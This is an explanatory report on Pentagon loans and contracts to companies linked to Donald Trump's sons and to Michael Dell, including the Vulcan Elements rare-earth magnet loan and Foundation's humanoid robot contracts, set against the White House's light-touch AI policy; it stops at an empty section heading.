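# Pentagon awards to companies tied to Trump's sons and to Michael Dell, and the White House's light-touch AI policy

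## What was reported in September 2026, and who is involved

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Pentagon has promised money to several companies in which his two eldest sons, Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump, hold an interest or an advisory post. It has also signed a software agreement worth up to $9.7 billion with Dell Technologies, whose founder, Michael Dell, is an ally of the president. Over the same period, the White House has favored few or no binding federal rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and has tried to limit what states can require. In September 2026, journalists and commentators began to ask whether the family's business interests had influenced that policy. The dispute centers on four awards (here meaning any federal loan, contract, purchase order or agreement).

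| Recipient | Amount | Type of award | Date | Link to the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Elements, a maker of rare-earth magnets | $620 million | Loan, promised on conditions | November 2025 | Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has a stake |
| Foundation Future Industries, a maker of humanoid robots | $24 million | Contract | April 2026 | Eric Trump is chief strategy adviser |
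| Powerus, a drone company | Undisclosed | Purchase order | First half of 2026 | Both sons are investors |
| Dell Technologies | Up to $9.7 billion | Blanket purchase agreement | By September 2026 | Michael Dell is an ally; the president bought Dell shares in early 2026 |

In October 2026, the progressive news site Common Dreams gave the sums for Vulcan and Foundation and noted that nobody had disclosed the size of the Powerus order. *The White House Intervened to Get a $620 Million Deal* (Faturechi, 2026), from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reported that 1789 Capital took an undisclosed stake in Vulcan about three months before the Pentagon announced its plan to lend to the company.

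### The September coverage

On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to allow time for safeguards. Trump replied two days later on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Olmsted (2026) reported the reply in The New Republic the same day, in *Trump and JD Vance Trash Tech CEOs’ Call for AI Guardrails*.

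Robert Reich, a labor secretary under President Clinton, had by the next morning traced the outburst to the sons' venture interests and to the profits from lightly regulated data centers, in *Follow the money* (2026). Truthdig ran a version of the essay on September 16 as *Why Does Trump Love AI?* (2026), which starts its explanation with the brothers' investment in American Data Centers, a cloud computing and AI infrastructure firm. Reich's column seems to be the earliest piece to connect the sons' AI ventures with that post. It is an opinion column, and it infers Trump's motive from what his family owns.

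The Washington Post reported on September 20 that Trump and his sons had invested heavily in the AI economy while he resisted calls for a slowdown, according to the headline copied that day by the Mastodon user JamesWNeal (2026). The subheading added that his decisions on AI could affect the value of his personal investments. *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026), on the political news site Political Wire, quotes two sentences from the article. In them, the Post found that the family's business empire was "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom and that Trump, unlike his recent predecessors, had put nothing in a blind trust and was still buying and selling stocks. This charge is narrower than Reich's. A president whose decisions can change the value of his own holdings has a conflict of interest even if he never thinks about those holdings, and reporters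 can establish the conflict from financial records without knowing his motives.

Other outlets then broadened the coverage. On September 24, IBTimes UK's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Safeguards as Family Investments Grow* (2026) discussed the family's interests in AI, data centers and defense-linked companies alongside the president's opposition to stricter safeguards. The next day, Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) relayed an investigation by the news site The Lever into wealthy technology executives who had given to pro-Trump causes, so it bears more on the president's allies than on his sons.

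Coverage in September 2026 added the argument about AI policy to a defense story that was already months old. ProPublica had published its account of the Vulcan loan in May, and the Post had tracked the sons' defense investments through the summer. It is unclear which outlet first listed all four awards alongside Trump's refusal to regulate AI.

### The sons, their firms and Michael Dell

Both sons are vice presidents of the Trump Organization, the family's private company, and neither holds an official role in the federal government. The Post reported, in a passage that the data blog FlowingData reproduced, that neither had notable experience in defense technology before he began investing heavily in companies that wanted federal contracts.

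Donald Trump Jr., the elder son, has repeatedly argued that the United States needs factories able to mass-produce drones against a threat from China, according to Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026). He has also had some informal influence at the Pentagon. He reportedly helped screen candidates for its top jobs after the 2024 election, which Senator Warren's office (2026) raised in January. He also follows the politics of AI as an investor. *Donald Trump Jr. signals investors underestimated AI pushback* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he signaled at an Axios conference in November that investors had underestimated the public pushback against the technology.

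Omeed Malik, co-founder and president of 1789 Capital, was on stage with him. Pro-Trump donors founded the venture capital firm in 2023, and Trump Jr. joined as a partner days after his father's election victory in November 2024. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has put the firm's assets at $150 million before Trump Jr. arrived and $3 billion since. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried the Post's reporting, Trump Jr. does not sit on the committee that chooses the firm's investments, but he shares in the profit as a partner. So 1789's decision to buy into Vulcan was not formally his, but he gains if Vulcan does well.

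Eric Trump advises Foundation and has an indirect stake in Powerus. The Trump Organization calls him "a passive investor" in a vehicle that holds interests in Powerus and many other companies. The Associated Press describes Powerus as partly owned by the president's two oldest sons. Democracy Defenders Fund's *The Family Legacy* (2026) lists Powerus under Dominari Holdings, a financial company. The brothers together hold roughly 12 percent of Dominari, which owns 90 percent of American Ventures, an investment firm that managed $1.04 billion across 21 vehicles as of early April, according to The Daily Beast. The amount each brother committed is not public.

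Michael Dell founded and still runs the computer company Dell. He is an ally of the president, not a relative. In December 2025 he and his wife, Susan, pledged $6.25 billion for "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that the president's 2025 tax law created. The money goes to the children, not to Trump, but it supports a program named after him.

Trump himself has a financial link to Dell. The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News published as *How Trump has used the presidency to benefit himself and his allies* (2026), that he made more than 3,600 stock trades in the first quarter of 2026, worth far more than $100 million. Many were large purchases of shares in technology companies, including Dell and the chipmaker Nvidia, before his administration took actions that favored those companies.

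A blind trust is meant to prevent this situation. Politicians hand their assets to an independent trustee, who can trade them without telling the politicians, so they eventually no longer know which decisions would benefit them financially. Trump has no such arrangement, although his side has sometimes used the term. In May, Eric Trump wrote that the family's assets were in "a blind trust" that large financial institutions had invested in broad market indexes, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House describes the trust as "managed by his children", and Good Morning America pointed out that a blind trust would typically have an independent trustee.

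The Trump Organization's better argument is that nobody in the family picks the stocks. It told Fortune that outside institutions have "sole and exclusive authority over all investment decisions" and trade through automated systems. Automation could well explain the number of trades, since software that copies an index by buying each stock individually will trade constantly. If this account is accurate, it also answers the suspicion that Trump buys on inside knowledge. But the trust is still not blind, because Trump can see what he owns from the trades listed in his public ethics filings.

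### What the sons and the White House say

The sons responded in general terms in October, after ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) counted more than $6 billion in active or promised government contracts for defense companies they had backed. A spokesperson for the brothers denied any wrongdoing and told ABC News that Don and Eric are experienced business leaders who built and invested in companies for decades before their father ran for office. The spokesperson said they choose investments on their own judgment and "do not seek to influence, direct, or participate in any government decision", including procurement and awards. The spokesperson called portraying ordinary investing as improper "a deliberate distortion of the facts."

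White House and Pentagon officials have said there is nothing inappropriate about the president's sons investing in companies that do business with the government. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, dismissed the subject as a narrative that Democrats have pushed for a decade and said "there are no conflicts of interest."

The spokesperson's statement covers what the brothers do, but not how officials treat a company they know is tied to the brothers. Faturechi reported that the request to push the Vulcan loan through came from the White House, while Trump Jr., the Pentagon and Vulcan all said that he had no part in it. Both accounts can be true, so even a truthful denial of lobbying does not settle whether a company had an advantage.

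### Loans, contracts, orders and their sizes

News stories tend to call all of these awards "contracts", and then to add them up. They are different things.

A loan has to be paid back. Suppose the Pentagon lends a factory owner $10 million at 5 percent interest when a bank would have charged 12 percent. The owner saves $700,000 in the first year and may find it easier to persuade private investors, but still owes the $10 million. A contract pays for work or goods, and the company keeps the money if it delivers. For example, an army might pay a robot maker $2 million to build two machines and run them through six months of trials. A purchase order is an offer to buy a stated quantity at a stated price, such as 50 drones at $10,000 each. It binds both sides once the supplier accepts it or starts work. Dell's blanket purchase agreement fixes prices and terms in advance, and military offices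 place orders under it as needed.

The size of an award also depends on when it is measured. A department might sign a five-year software agreement with a ceiling, or spending limit, of $100 million, and it may never spend close to that much. In the first year it orders $8 million in licenses. That amount is an obligation, which the department is legally bound to pay. By December the supplier has delivered and billed for part of the order, and the Treasury has made a payment of $3 million. A reporter could accurately call this agreement a $100 million, $8 million or $3 million deal.

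ABC News reported that Anduril, a weapons maker in which 1789 Capital has a stake, had received about $1.8 billion from 135 contracts since the investment. It listed separately the $2.9 billion that the administration had just said the Navy would put toward a new plant in Maryland. Some of the $1.8 billion may not have been paid to Anduril yet, because ABC's figure came from SAM.gov, the official contracting site, where contract records generally list obligations rather than payments.

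The four awards are at different points on this scale, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total. Vulcan's $620 million was a conditional commitment when the Pentagon announced it, meaning a promise to lend if the company met certain conditions. No money had been paid at that stage, so Common Dreams overstated what the Pentagon announced when it wrote that Vulcan "received" the loan. Dell's $9.7 billion is a ceiling, Foundation's $24 million is the stated value of a contract, and the Powerus order has no public price.

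### How much of this is about AI

The awards have less to do with AI policy than the September headlines suggest. Foundation's humanoid robots and Powerus's interceptor drones do use AI. Vulcan makes magnets for the motors in drones and many other kinds of equipment, and a federal rule on AI developers would not apply to a magnet factory. Dell's agreement is mostly for office software licenses. Office programs increasingly include AI features, but the Pentagon would buy them under any AI policy. The robot contract is the only clear AI purchase with a published price, and the ceiling on Dell's agreement is about 400 times as large.

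The family's exposure to AI rules lies mostly outside these awards, including in the sons' investment in American Data Centers, whose business depends on how fast the country builds computing capacity, and in the Nvidia shares that Democracy Defenders Fund lists under the president's revocable trust. In *Data Centers*, published by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the group's co-president Robert Weissman attributed Trump's enthusiasm for data centers to his family's investments in them and to the influence of his allies in the technology industry.

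## The $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements

Reporters have linked the Vulcan loan more closely to the White House than any of the other three awards. In May 2026 Faturechi reported that Peter Navarro, the president's senior counselor for trade and manufacturing, had asked the Pentagon to make the loan. By early December 2026 nobody had reported that the Pentagon had paid out any of the $620 million.

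### The company and its magnets

Vulcan makes magnets in North Carolina from neodymium, iron and boron. These are the strongest permanent magnets in wide use, so engineers choose them for motors that must be small and light. Vulcan Elements (2025) listed drones, satellites, robots, chipmaking machines, AI data centers and nearly all military equipment among the uses in its announcement of the deal.

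Neodymium is a rare earth, one of 17 chemically similar metals. These metals are generally easy to find but hard to separate from the materials they are bonded to, and China dominates that separation work. In 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earths, which showed how much American weapons makers depend on it. Faturechi's starkest example is samarium, which goes into magnets that help guide Tomahawk missiles and start the engines of F-35 fighter jets. As of 2025, China produced the world's entire supply of samarium. Samarium magnets are a different product from Vulcan's, so expanding Vulcan would not by itself end the dependence on China for samarium.

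John Maslin, a former Navy officer, launched Vulcan Elements in 2023 while a student at Harvard Business School. The company won small defense contracts, beginning under President Biden, and opened its first factory in March 2025. It had raised less than $10 million at about that time. In August 2025 it announced $65 million from investors, including 1789 Capital. Huffman and Garcia (2026), the senior Democrats on the House Natural Resources and Oversight committees, put its size that month at 30 employees and about 10 metric tons of magnets a year.

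Other counts of Vulcan's staff differ. Faturechi wrote that the company had fewer than 50 employees when the Pentagon announced the loan. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) put the number at eight as of November 2025, based on Small Business Administration records. That figure was probably out of date, since press reports had already put the staff at 30 in August. By any of these counts, Vulcan was tiny for a loan of this size. The $620 million is more than nine times what Vulcan had just raised and about two and a half times the $250 million at which investors had valued the company.

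### How the $1.4 billion adds up

The loan is the largest part of a package for Vulcan and ReElement Technologies, an Indiana refiner. ReElement would turn old magnets, electronic waste and mined material into purified rare-earth oxides, which Vulcan would turn into metal and then magnets. The companies aimed to make 10,000 metric tons of magnets a year, roughly a thousand times Vulcan's capacity in August 2025.

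| Money | For Vulcan | For ReElement |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from the Office of Strategic Capital | $620 million | $80 million |
| Commerce Department incentives | $50 million | None |
| Private capital | $550 million | $80 million |
| Total | $1.22 billion | $160 million |

The two totals come to $1.38 billion, which Vulcan rounded up to $1.4 billion. A little over half was to be public money. The Commerce Department's share comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes the semiconductor industry. The department justified using it for a magnet company by saying that chipmaking machines need these magnets.

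In return, the Commerce Department was to receive $50 million of Vulcan's shares, and the Pentagon was to receive warrants in both companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it becomes more valuable if the share price rises. The announcements did not give the number of warrants or their price. As of May 2026, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had received the warrants, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon doubts over rare earths deal provoke White House clash*.

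Vulcan and the Commerce Department announced the package on November 3, 2025. The Pentagon's own release, the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment*, followed on November 21. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Lends $700 Million to Vulcan, ReElement for Magnets* (2025) confirms that date. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) ABC News incorrectly dates the loan to August, the month Vulcan announced 1789's investment. Huffman and Garcia's letter correctly dates the commitment to November in one passage but puts it in December in another.

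### How the office chooses and checks borrowers

The Biden administration created the Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to help companies move from a working technology to full-scale production, which often takes longer than private investors will wait. By law, its director must weigh how far an investment serves the country's security or economic interests, whether federal money would speed up the result, and whether the investment is creditworthy. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026) sets out these criteria and describes the office's first direct loans, which were to be between $10 million and $150 million each. Companies had to apply by February 2025, and the office received more than 200 applications seeking $8.9 billion, when only $984 million was available.

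The Department of Defense's *Application Part 1* (2024), a late draft of the loan form, indicates how the office vetted applicants. A company could first talk informally with the office about whether it was likely to qualify. It then submitted a short project summary with audited accounts, a financial model, a bank reference and the names of its ultimate owners. It had to say whether it had tried to borrow elsewhere and how it would repay the loan. Staff initially assessed eligibility and viability, then invited the better candidates to file a second, longer application.

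Under the same form, the office could offer money without publishing a formal notice, so lending to a company that had not entered an open competition would not in itself have broken its procedures.

Under Trump, that exception seems to have become the usual practice. The tax and spending law he signed in July 2025 helped raise the office's lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion, half of it for critical minerals. Congress set aside $500 million to support the minerals lending. Federal lending programs reserve money only for expected losses, since most borrowers should repay. If Vulcan drew the full $620 million and repaid nothing, the loss would exceed the reserve.

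Former Wall Street executives took over the office. Faturechi interviewed more than a dozen people who had worked there or dealt with it, and some said the new leaders relied on their own networks rather than on applications. One former official described the approach as going into the market to find what the administration wanted. People involved in the older process conceded that it was slow and bureaucratic.

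The change makes the choice of Vulcan hard to check. A competition would have produced a ranking of applicants, and an outsider could have asked why one company ranked above another. The office must report each year to the armed services committees, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it doesn't have to publish the report.

### From 1789's investment to the announcement

Maslin met Democratic staff of the Natural Resources Committee on April 16, 2026, at his own request, and described how 1789 came to invest in Vulcan. According to Huffman and Garcia, he said that Altimeter Capital, which led the August funding round, had introduced Vulcan to 1789, and that he understood 1789 to be politically connected. They say he also told staff that Donald Trump Jr. came up at a July 2025 meeting with the firm, and that he responded, "I don't want to play that game." The lawmakers took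 this to mean he was refusing political favors. They have not published a transcript of the staff meeting.

Vulcan announced the investment, whose size is still undisclosed, on August 11, 2025.

Staff at the Office of Strategic Capital learned around September or October that the White House wanted a loan for Vulcan, an official involved in the deal told Faturechi. The request came from Navarro. The office was considering dozens of companies, and a Pentagon official said Vulcan's was the only deal that a top aide to the president had initiated. Vetting normally takes many months, but another person involved said defense officials asked for unusual speed and staff worked late nights to finish in weeks. "The call came from the White House: We have to get this done," this person said.

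Navarro and Trump Jr. are friends. Trump Jr. visited Navarro in prison, where he served a sentence for defying a congressional subpoena, and Navarro named Trump Jr. in the dedication of his latest book. In late October 2025, about a week before Vulcan announced the package, Trump Jr. had Navarro on his streaming show and urged his nearly two million subscribers to buy the book. They talked about rare earths and China but did not mention Vulcan. One of the defense officials said Navarro's request had reached the Pentagon not long before.

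Other companies were trying to get the office's attention. The chief executive of Patriot Critical Minerals, a tungsten mining company in Nevada, said it had hired a lobbyist who knew someone formerly connected to the office, and that this person introduced the company to a current staff member. The office had already considered the company for a loan and turned it down. A defense official said Unusual Machines, a drone parts maker that Trump Jr. advises and partly owns, was also under review.

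The evidence for these events varies in strength. Public documents and broadcasts establish the investment, the friendship and the announcements. Faturechi attributed Navarro's request to interviews and Defense Department records without specifying what came from each. He found Patriot's rejection in the records, but not the reason for it. Everything about the speed of the work, the pressure on staff and Vulcan's unique position among the candidates comes from people he did not name. They were well placed to know, but only one person is the source for the claim that no other deal began with a top aide, which is the claim that most makes Vulcan look like an exception.

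Faturechi also reported that it was unclear how the request reached the Pentagon and whether it was an order or a recommendation. Huffman and Garcia went further in August, telling Maslin that Navarro had "directed" staff to push the deal through and that his intervention was "the extent of the award process." Nobody has shown that this is what happened. Even in the account that describes a rushed deal, staff worked on it for weeks, and the commitment left further checks to be done before any payment.

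### The replies

A Pentagon spokesperson told Faturechi that no company receives preferential treatment and that investors and political connections "play absolutely no role" in funding decisions. The spokesperson said of the deal's speed that officials balance "lightning speed with rigorous diligence." The White House said Navarro and the Pentagon were working with each other and with private industry to secure the supply of critical minerals "at Trump Speed."

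Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said he does not talk to federal officials about the companies he invests in, did not speak to Navarro about Vulcan and "has no knowledge about how this deal came together." 1789 said it played no role and learned of the loan only when it became public.

Maslin told reporters that Vulcan had received no political favoritism. Northey (2025), in *'Never met Donald Trump Jr.'*, reported that the company insisted in December 2025 that politics had nothing to do with the loan. Vulcan did not respond to Faturechi's questions for the May story. If Navarro acted on his own, or to please a friend, the company might not have known, so Maslin may well have believed what he said.

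Navarro first called the story "fake news on steroids", and ProPublica's *Lawmakers Demand Answers After the White House Initiated a $620M Loan* (2026) quotes a text message in which he dismissed the lawmakers' charges as hyperbole and "more fake news." But when Scheyder and Renshaw of Reuters asked him about the loans in July, he said he had advocated for the Vulcan and ReElement package as part of the effort to build domestic supply chains, which he presented as ordinary policy work. His statement does not confirm that he started the process or that staff had to rush. Because he has acknowledged pushing for the loan, the dispute since July has been about why he did so and how much difference it made.

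### Whether the strategic case explains the choice

Concern about Chinese control of rare earths is bipartisan and predates the Trump sons' investments in defense. The Pentagon had already made a large agreement with MP Materials, a Nevada rare-earth mining company, before it announced the Vulcan loan. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the new loans would build on that agreement. A magnet factory also suits the office's purpose, since it costs a great deal before it earns anything. The Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Signs $500 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* announced a similar loan commitment to Phoenix Tailings, a rare-earth processor. The size of Vulcan's loan is therefore weak evidence of favoritism on its own.

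Navarro's defense of ReElement also suggests a policy motive. In May 2026 Bloomberg asked ReElement about Pentagon doubts over its $80 million loan. Shortly afterward, Navarro contacted Bloomberg to complain about the "due diligence cops" at the Office of Strategic Capital, who he said were holding back small, innovative companies. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported that the president's sons had a stake in ReElement. If Navarro fights that hard for a company without a known family tie, he may have backed Vulcan for the same reasons. The comparison is weaker because ReElement was also Vulcan's intended supplier, so helping one helped the other.

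The strategic argument explains why the government should lend to some company, but not why it should choose Vulcan. To its credit, Vulcan had made magnets at its own factory and delivered them to customers, but it had never run anything like the plant it proposed to build. The administration has not published a comparison with other magnet makers or explained why Vulcan deserved a loan several times larger than the office's first program allowed. The Pentagon may have such an explanation in its files, and it would be the best answer to the charge of favoritism, but the Pentagon has not provided it when lawmakers have asked.

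### What lawmakers asked

Three Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon in January 2026 about awards to companies in 1789's portfolio, including Vulcan. The Pentagon answered in March that its conflict-of-interest review covers only the financial disclosure forms of its contracting employees, according to Public Trust Tracker's *$620M Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements* (2026). Such a review would not reveal a stake held by the president's son. The same month, Republicans on a House Natural Resources subcommittee defeated a Democratic motion to subpoena Trump Jr. over the loan in a 5-2 vote.

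ProPublica's story gave Democrats more specific questions. On June 2 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Mazie Hirono, with Representatives Jason Crow and Mike Levin, wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The letter, from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), asked:

- whether Navarro had contacted the Pentagon about Vulcan, at whose direction, and whom he spoke to
- what reasons he gave
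- whether anyone at the White House reviewed the ethics of the contact beforehand
- whether the president knew
- whether officials had made similar contacts about other companies linked to the family

They wanted answers by June 16.

On July 30 Senators Adam Schiff, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to David Lorch, director of the Office of Strategic Capital. They noted that the Vulcan loan made up roughly 13 percent of the capital the office had committed by January 2026. They asked for the loan's exact terms and the names of every White House official who had contacted the office about it. They also asked which of the office's staff Trump Jr. had interviewed or recommended, and whether any of them had negotiated with Vulcan. The senators did not offer evidence that he had picked anyone at the office. They asked Lorch to preserve all records and reply by August 28.

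Huffman and Garcia wrote to Maslin on August 11. At the April meeting he had promised them Vulcan's anti-corruption policy, its loan agreement with the Pentagon, its agreement with the Commerce Department and a list of its contacts at 1789, but he had sent none of these. The two lawmakers repeated those requests and added thirteen more, including requests for the size of 1789's stake and any assessment of whether Vulcan could reach 10,000 tons a year without ReElement. They set a deadline of August 25.

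No answer to the June, July or August letters appears to be public. The senders are in the minority and cannot force a reply. Some have also asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine awards to companies tied to the family.

### Whether the loan has closed

In November 2025 the Pentagon said both borrowers still had to meet financial, legal, technical and other requirements before "financial close", the point at which the parties complete the loan agreement. It did not publish the detailed conditions or a deadline.

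ReElement did not get that far. Officials vetting the company doubted its long-term revenue forecasts and its ability to scale up its technology. In July two administration officials told Scheyder and Renshaw that it had stopped seeking the $80 million loan after struggling to satisfy the checks. Its chief executive, Mark Jensen, said instead that the company preferred to raise money from investors and avoid debt. Semiconductor Today's *ReElement awarded $25m from Industrial Base Fund* reported that the Pentagon then put $25 million from another program toward ReElement's refinery in Indiana. Navarro had publicly attacked the office's staff for their caution over the $80 million loan, so the outcome is some evidence that they could still resist him, at least after the announcement.

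It also leaves a problem for Vulcan, which planned to make its magnets from ReElement's oxides. Huffman and Garcia warned that Vulcan could end up without a supplier, but ReElement has raised $200 million privately and says it is going ahead with the refinery. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ending ReElement's loan would not affect Vulcan's.

Vulcan told Reuters in July that its own loan "remains on track", and administration officials agreed. No later report shows that the loan has closed. Follow the Grift's *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026), an entry in an online ledger of the family's dealings, states that no disbursement has been reported. The Pentagon could have closed the loan without announcing it, but on the public record it was still a conditional commitment in early December 2026, more than a year after the release.

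### The $35 million that Vulcan did receive

The Commerce Department's smaller award has moved further. In November 2025 it was a non-binding letter of intent for $50 million. *A Donald Trump Jr.-Linked Company Didn't Meet Requirements for Government Money* (Faturechi, 2026) reported on December 4 that the department had paid Vulcan a first installment of $35 million by September 2026. The terms required Vulcan to spend $50 million on specified equipment before claiming the installment. Vulcan had spent about $42 million, but the department waived the condition and paid the installment in full.

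An official who was involved in the deal and knew about many other CHIPS awards called the waiver "one of a kind" and said some staff worried that Vulcan was again getting special treatment. The official also questioned why the government should pay the full amount if the company could reach the goal for less.

Vulcan responded that it had saved money. In *Feds Waived Rules to Pay Trump Jr.-Linked Firm Millions*, Ornedo (2026) quoted a company representative as saying that Vulcan had delivered "under budget" and secured twice the production capacity that the award was meant to fund. The representative added that Vulcan had not asked any investor to help with the money. According to EconoTimes' *ProPublica Reports $35 Million Commerce Payment to Trump Jr.-Linked Vulcan* (2026), the waiver documents include a similar explanation, that the company had bought more efficient equipment at a lower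 price. 1789's lawyer said the firm was a passive minority investor with no part in Vulcan's applications, negotiations or compliance. The Commerce Department said that it was following the contract and that payments required proof of eligible expenses.

If the equipment performs as Vulcan describes, the waiver is easy to defend, because holding the company to the original figure would have rewarded overspending. The payment was also less than the $42 million Vulcan spent. It is harder to explain why the department did not reduce the installment in proportion. It had agreed to pay $35 million against $50 million of spending, or 70 percent. At that rate, Vulcan would have received about $29 million, so the waiver was worth roughly $6 million to the company. The only public evidence on whether other companies could have had the same treatment is the official's statement that they had never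 seen another company miss a spending requirement and still receive full payment.

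## The humanoid robot contract for Marine Corps tests

Foundation Future Industries, the San Francisco robot maker that Eric Trump advises, probably does not hold the $24 million Pentagon contract that most news reports attribute to it. Federal spending records reportedly list only $3.22 million in contracts, all held by a subsidiary. A research institute that works with the subsidiary has a Navy contract worth up to $24.8 million, which may be the source of the reported figure.

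### The company and its founders

Sankaet Pathak, Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc founded Foundation in spring 2024. Pathak, the chief executive, previously ran Synapse, which connected banks with financial apps. Synapse filed for bankruptcy that April, and an estimated $85 million of customers' money was still missing in August, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. Sethi ran Tribe Capital, the investment firm that led Foundation's first funding round. LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps and co-founded another robot company, Cobalt Robotics.

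Foundation had a credibility problem almost immediately. In June 2024, CNBC reported that the company had been telling potential investors that General Motors had committed to invest and placed a $300 million order. General Motors denied all of it, and LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" that the marketing materials existed, as The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* recounts. The episode matters because most of what journalists have written about the robots, the contracts and the tests in Ukraine originally came from the company.

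Foundation first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses, then turned to defense in 2025. A former employee quoted in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) said the change prompted at least two people to quit. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* reports that Foundation broke with large robotics companies, which have pledged not to arm their machines.

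### What the robot can do

The company's first model, the Phantom MK-1, is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 176 pounds and walks at 1.7 meters per second, a brisk human pace. It has eight cameras. *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026) lists 29 degrees of freedom, the separate ways its joints can bend or turn. The Next Web's lower figure of 19 covers only the upper body.

The control system uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help turn general instructions into movement. If an operator told the robot to fetch a crate from a truck, for example, the software would have to work out the walking, reaching and lifting. A person can also supervise the robot and steer it remotely.

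The MK-1 is far from able to do a soldier's job. It can carry only about 44 pounds, isn't waterproof and lacks the battery life for long deployments, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026). In July 2026, visitors watched it try to load mortar shells and fail to finish in 15 minutes. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology was "a decade or even more" behind what the market expected.

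Defense analysts disagree about whether an army should want a robot with legs. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that people built stairwells, ladders and basements for human bodies, so a humanoid could go where a tracked vehicle can't. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution disagrees, pointing to Ukraine, where armies have needed machines they can build quickly and cheaply. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* quotes both. The MK-1 costs about $150,000, which supports Sisson's argument for now.

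### What happened in Ukraine

Foundation announced that it had sent two MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February 2026, and called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theater. Levytska (2026), in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, cited a Time magazine report that the robots' first job was to support reconnaissance at the front. Pathak later told CNBC that the tests had proved the robots could pick up supplies in places where soldiers risk enemy fire. According to a BBC report carried by Hiru News, the Ukrainian military was still testing the two robots.

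Focal News gives a different account. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology organization, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc then wrote in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo."

Focal News is a small local outlet, but it names its witnesses, and LeBlanc had a strong incentive to defend the original story. The reports of successful tests rely largely on the company's own claims. No test results appear to be public, so the trip is poor evidence that the robots work.

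### Where the $24 million comes from

On April 3, 2026, Semafor reported that Foundation had recently signed a $24 million deal with the Pentagon. Later that month, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described it as a single contract to test robots that would breach enemy sites. Some outlets called it a contract for Marine Corps tests, but The Next Web and eWeek described several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force totaling $24 million. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) traced the money to Foundation's 2024 purchase of a smaller company, Boardwalk Robotics.

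According to Focal News, federal spending records list four contracts with Boardwalk, worth $3.22 million in total, but no $24 million contract with Foundation.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit in Pensacola, holds a contract of the right size, but Foundation does not. In August 2025 the Office of Naval Research awarded IHMC a contract worth up to $24,817,299 for a humanoid robot called Squadbot V3. eWeek's *Meet ‘Alex’* identifies Boardwalk as IHMC's commercial partner.

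| Award | Recipient | Paid by | Start | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupplyBot, a robot to resupply soldiers | Boardwalk | Army | October 2020 | $111,359 |
| Small-business research award | Boardwalk | Air Force | Not reported | About $1.8 million |
| Squadbot V3, a humanoid for outdoor urban use | IHMC | Office of Naval Research | August 2025 | Up to $24.8 million |

According to the contract database HigherGov, the Navy had obligated only $1.3 million for the Squadbot award by November 2025, about 5 percent of the ceiling. The contract covers IHMC's costs and pays no profit. IHMC won it through an open competition that drew 99 bids, but most were probably not for humanoid robots because the Navy was inviting research proposals of many kinds. HigherGov listed no subcontracts at that point, so there was no public sign of any of the money going to Boardwalk or Foundation.

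The most likely explanation is that someone counted the partner's contract as Foundation's own, since the amounts nearly match and the work is similar. That mistake would also help explain the Marine Corps label, because the Office of Naval Research serves both the Navy and the Marines. However, the contract's title doesn't mention the Marines or breaching.

In February 2026, NBC Bay Area reviewed federal contracting data and found at least $18 million in Army, Air Force and Navy contracts, according to eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026). Focal's later figure is much lower, at $3.22 million. Counting contract ceilings instead of obligations would produce a higher total, but it is unclear whether that explains the whole gap.

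Boardwalk's Army award came from the Small Business Innovation Research program, which pays small companies to develop technology that federal agencies might use. Companies compete for the first phase, usually a short feasibility study. If the work goes well, an agency can later give the same company a "Phase III" contract without a new competition. The Next Web reported that Foundation has a Phase III designation. This would make it easier for the Pentagon to buy robots directly from Foundation but does not guarantee an order.

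### Eric Trump's part

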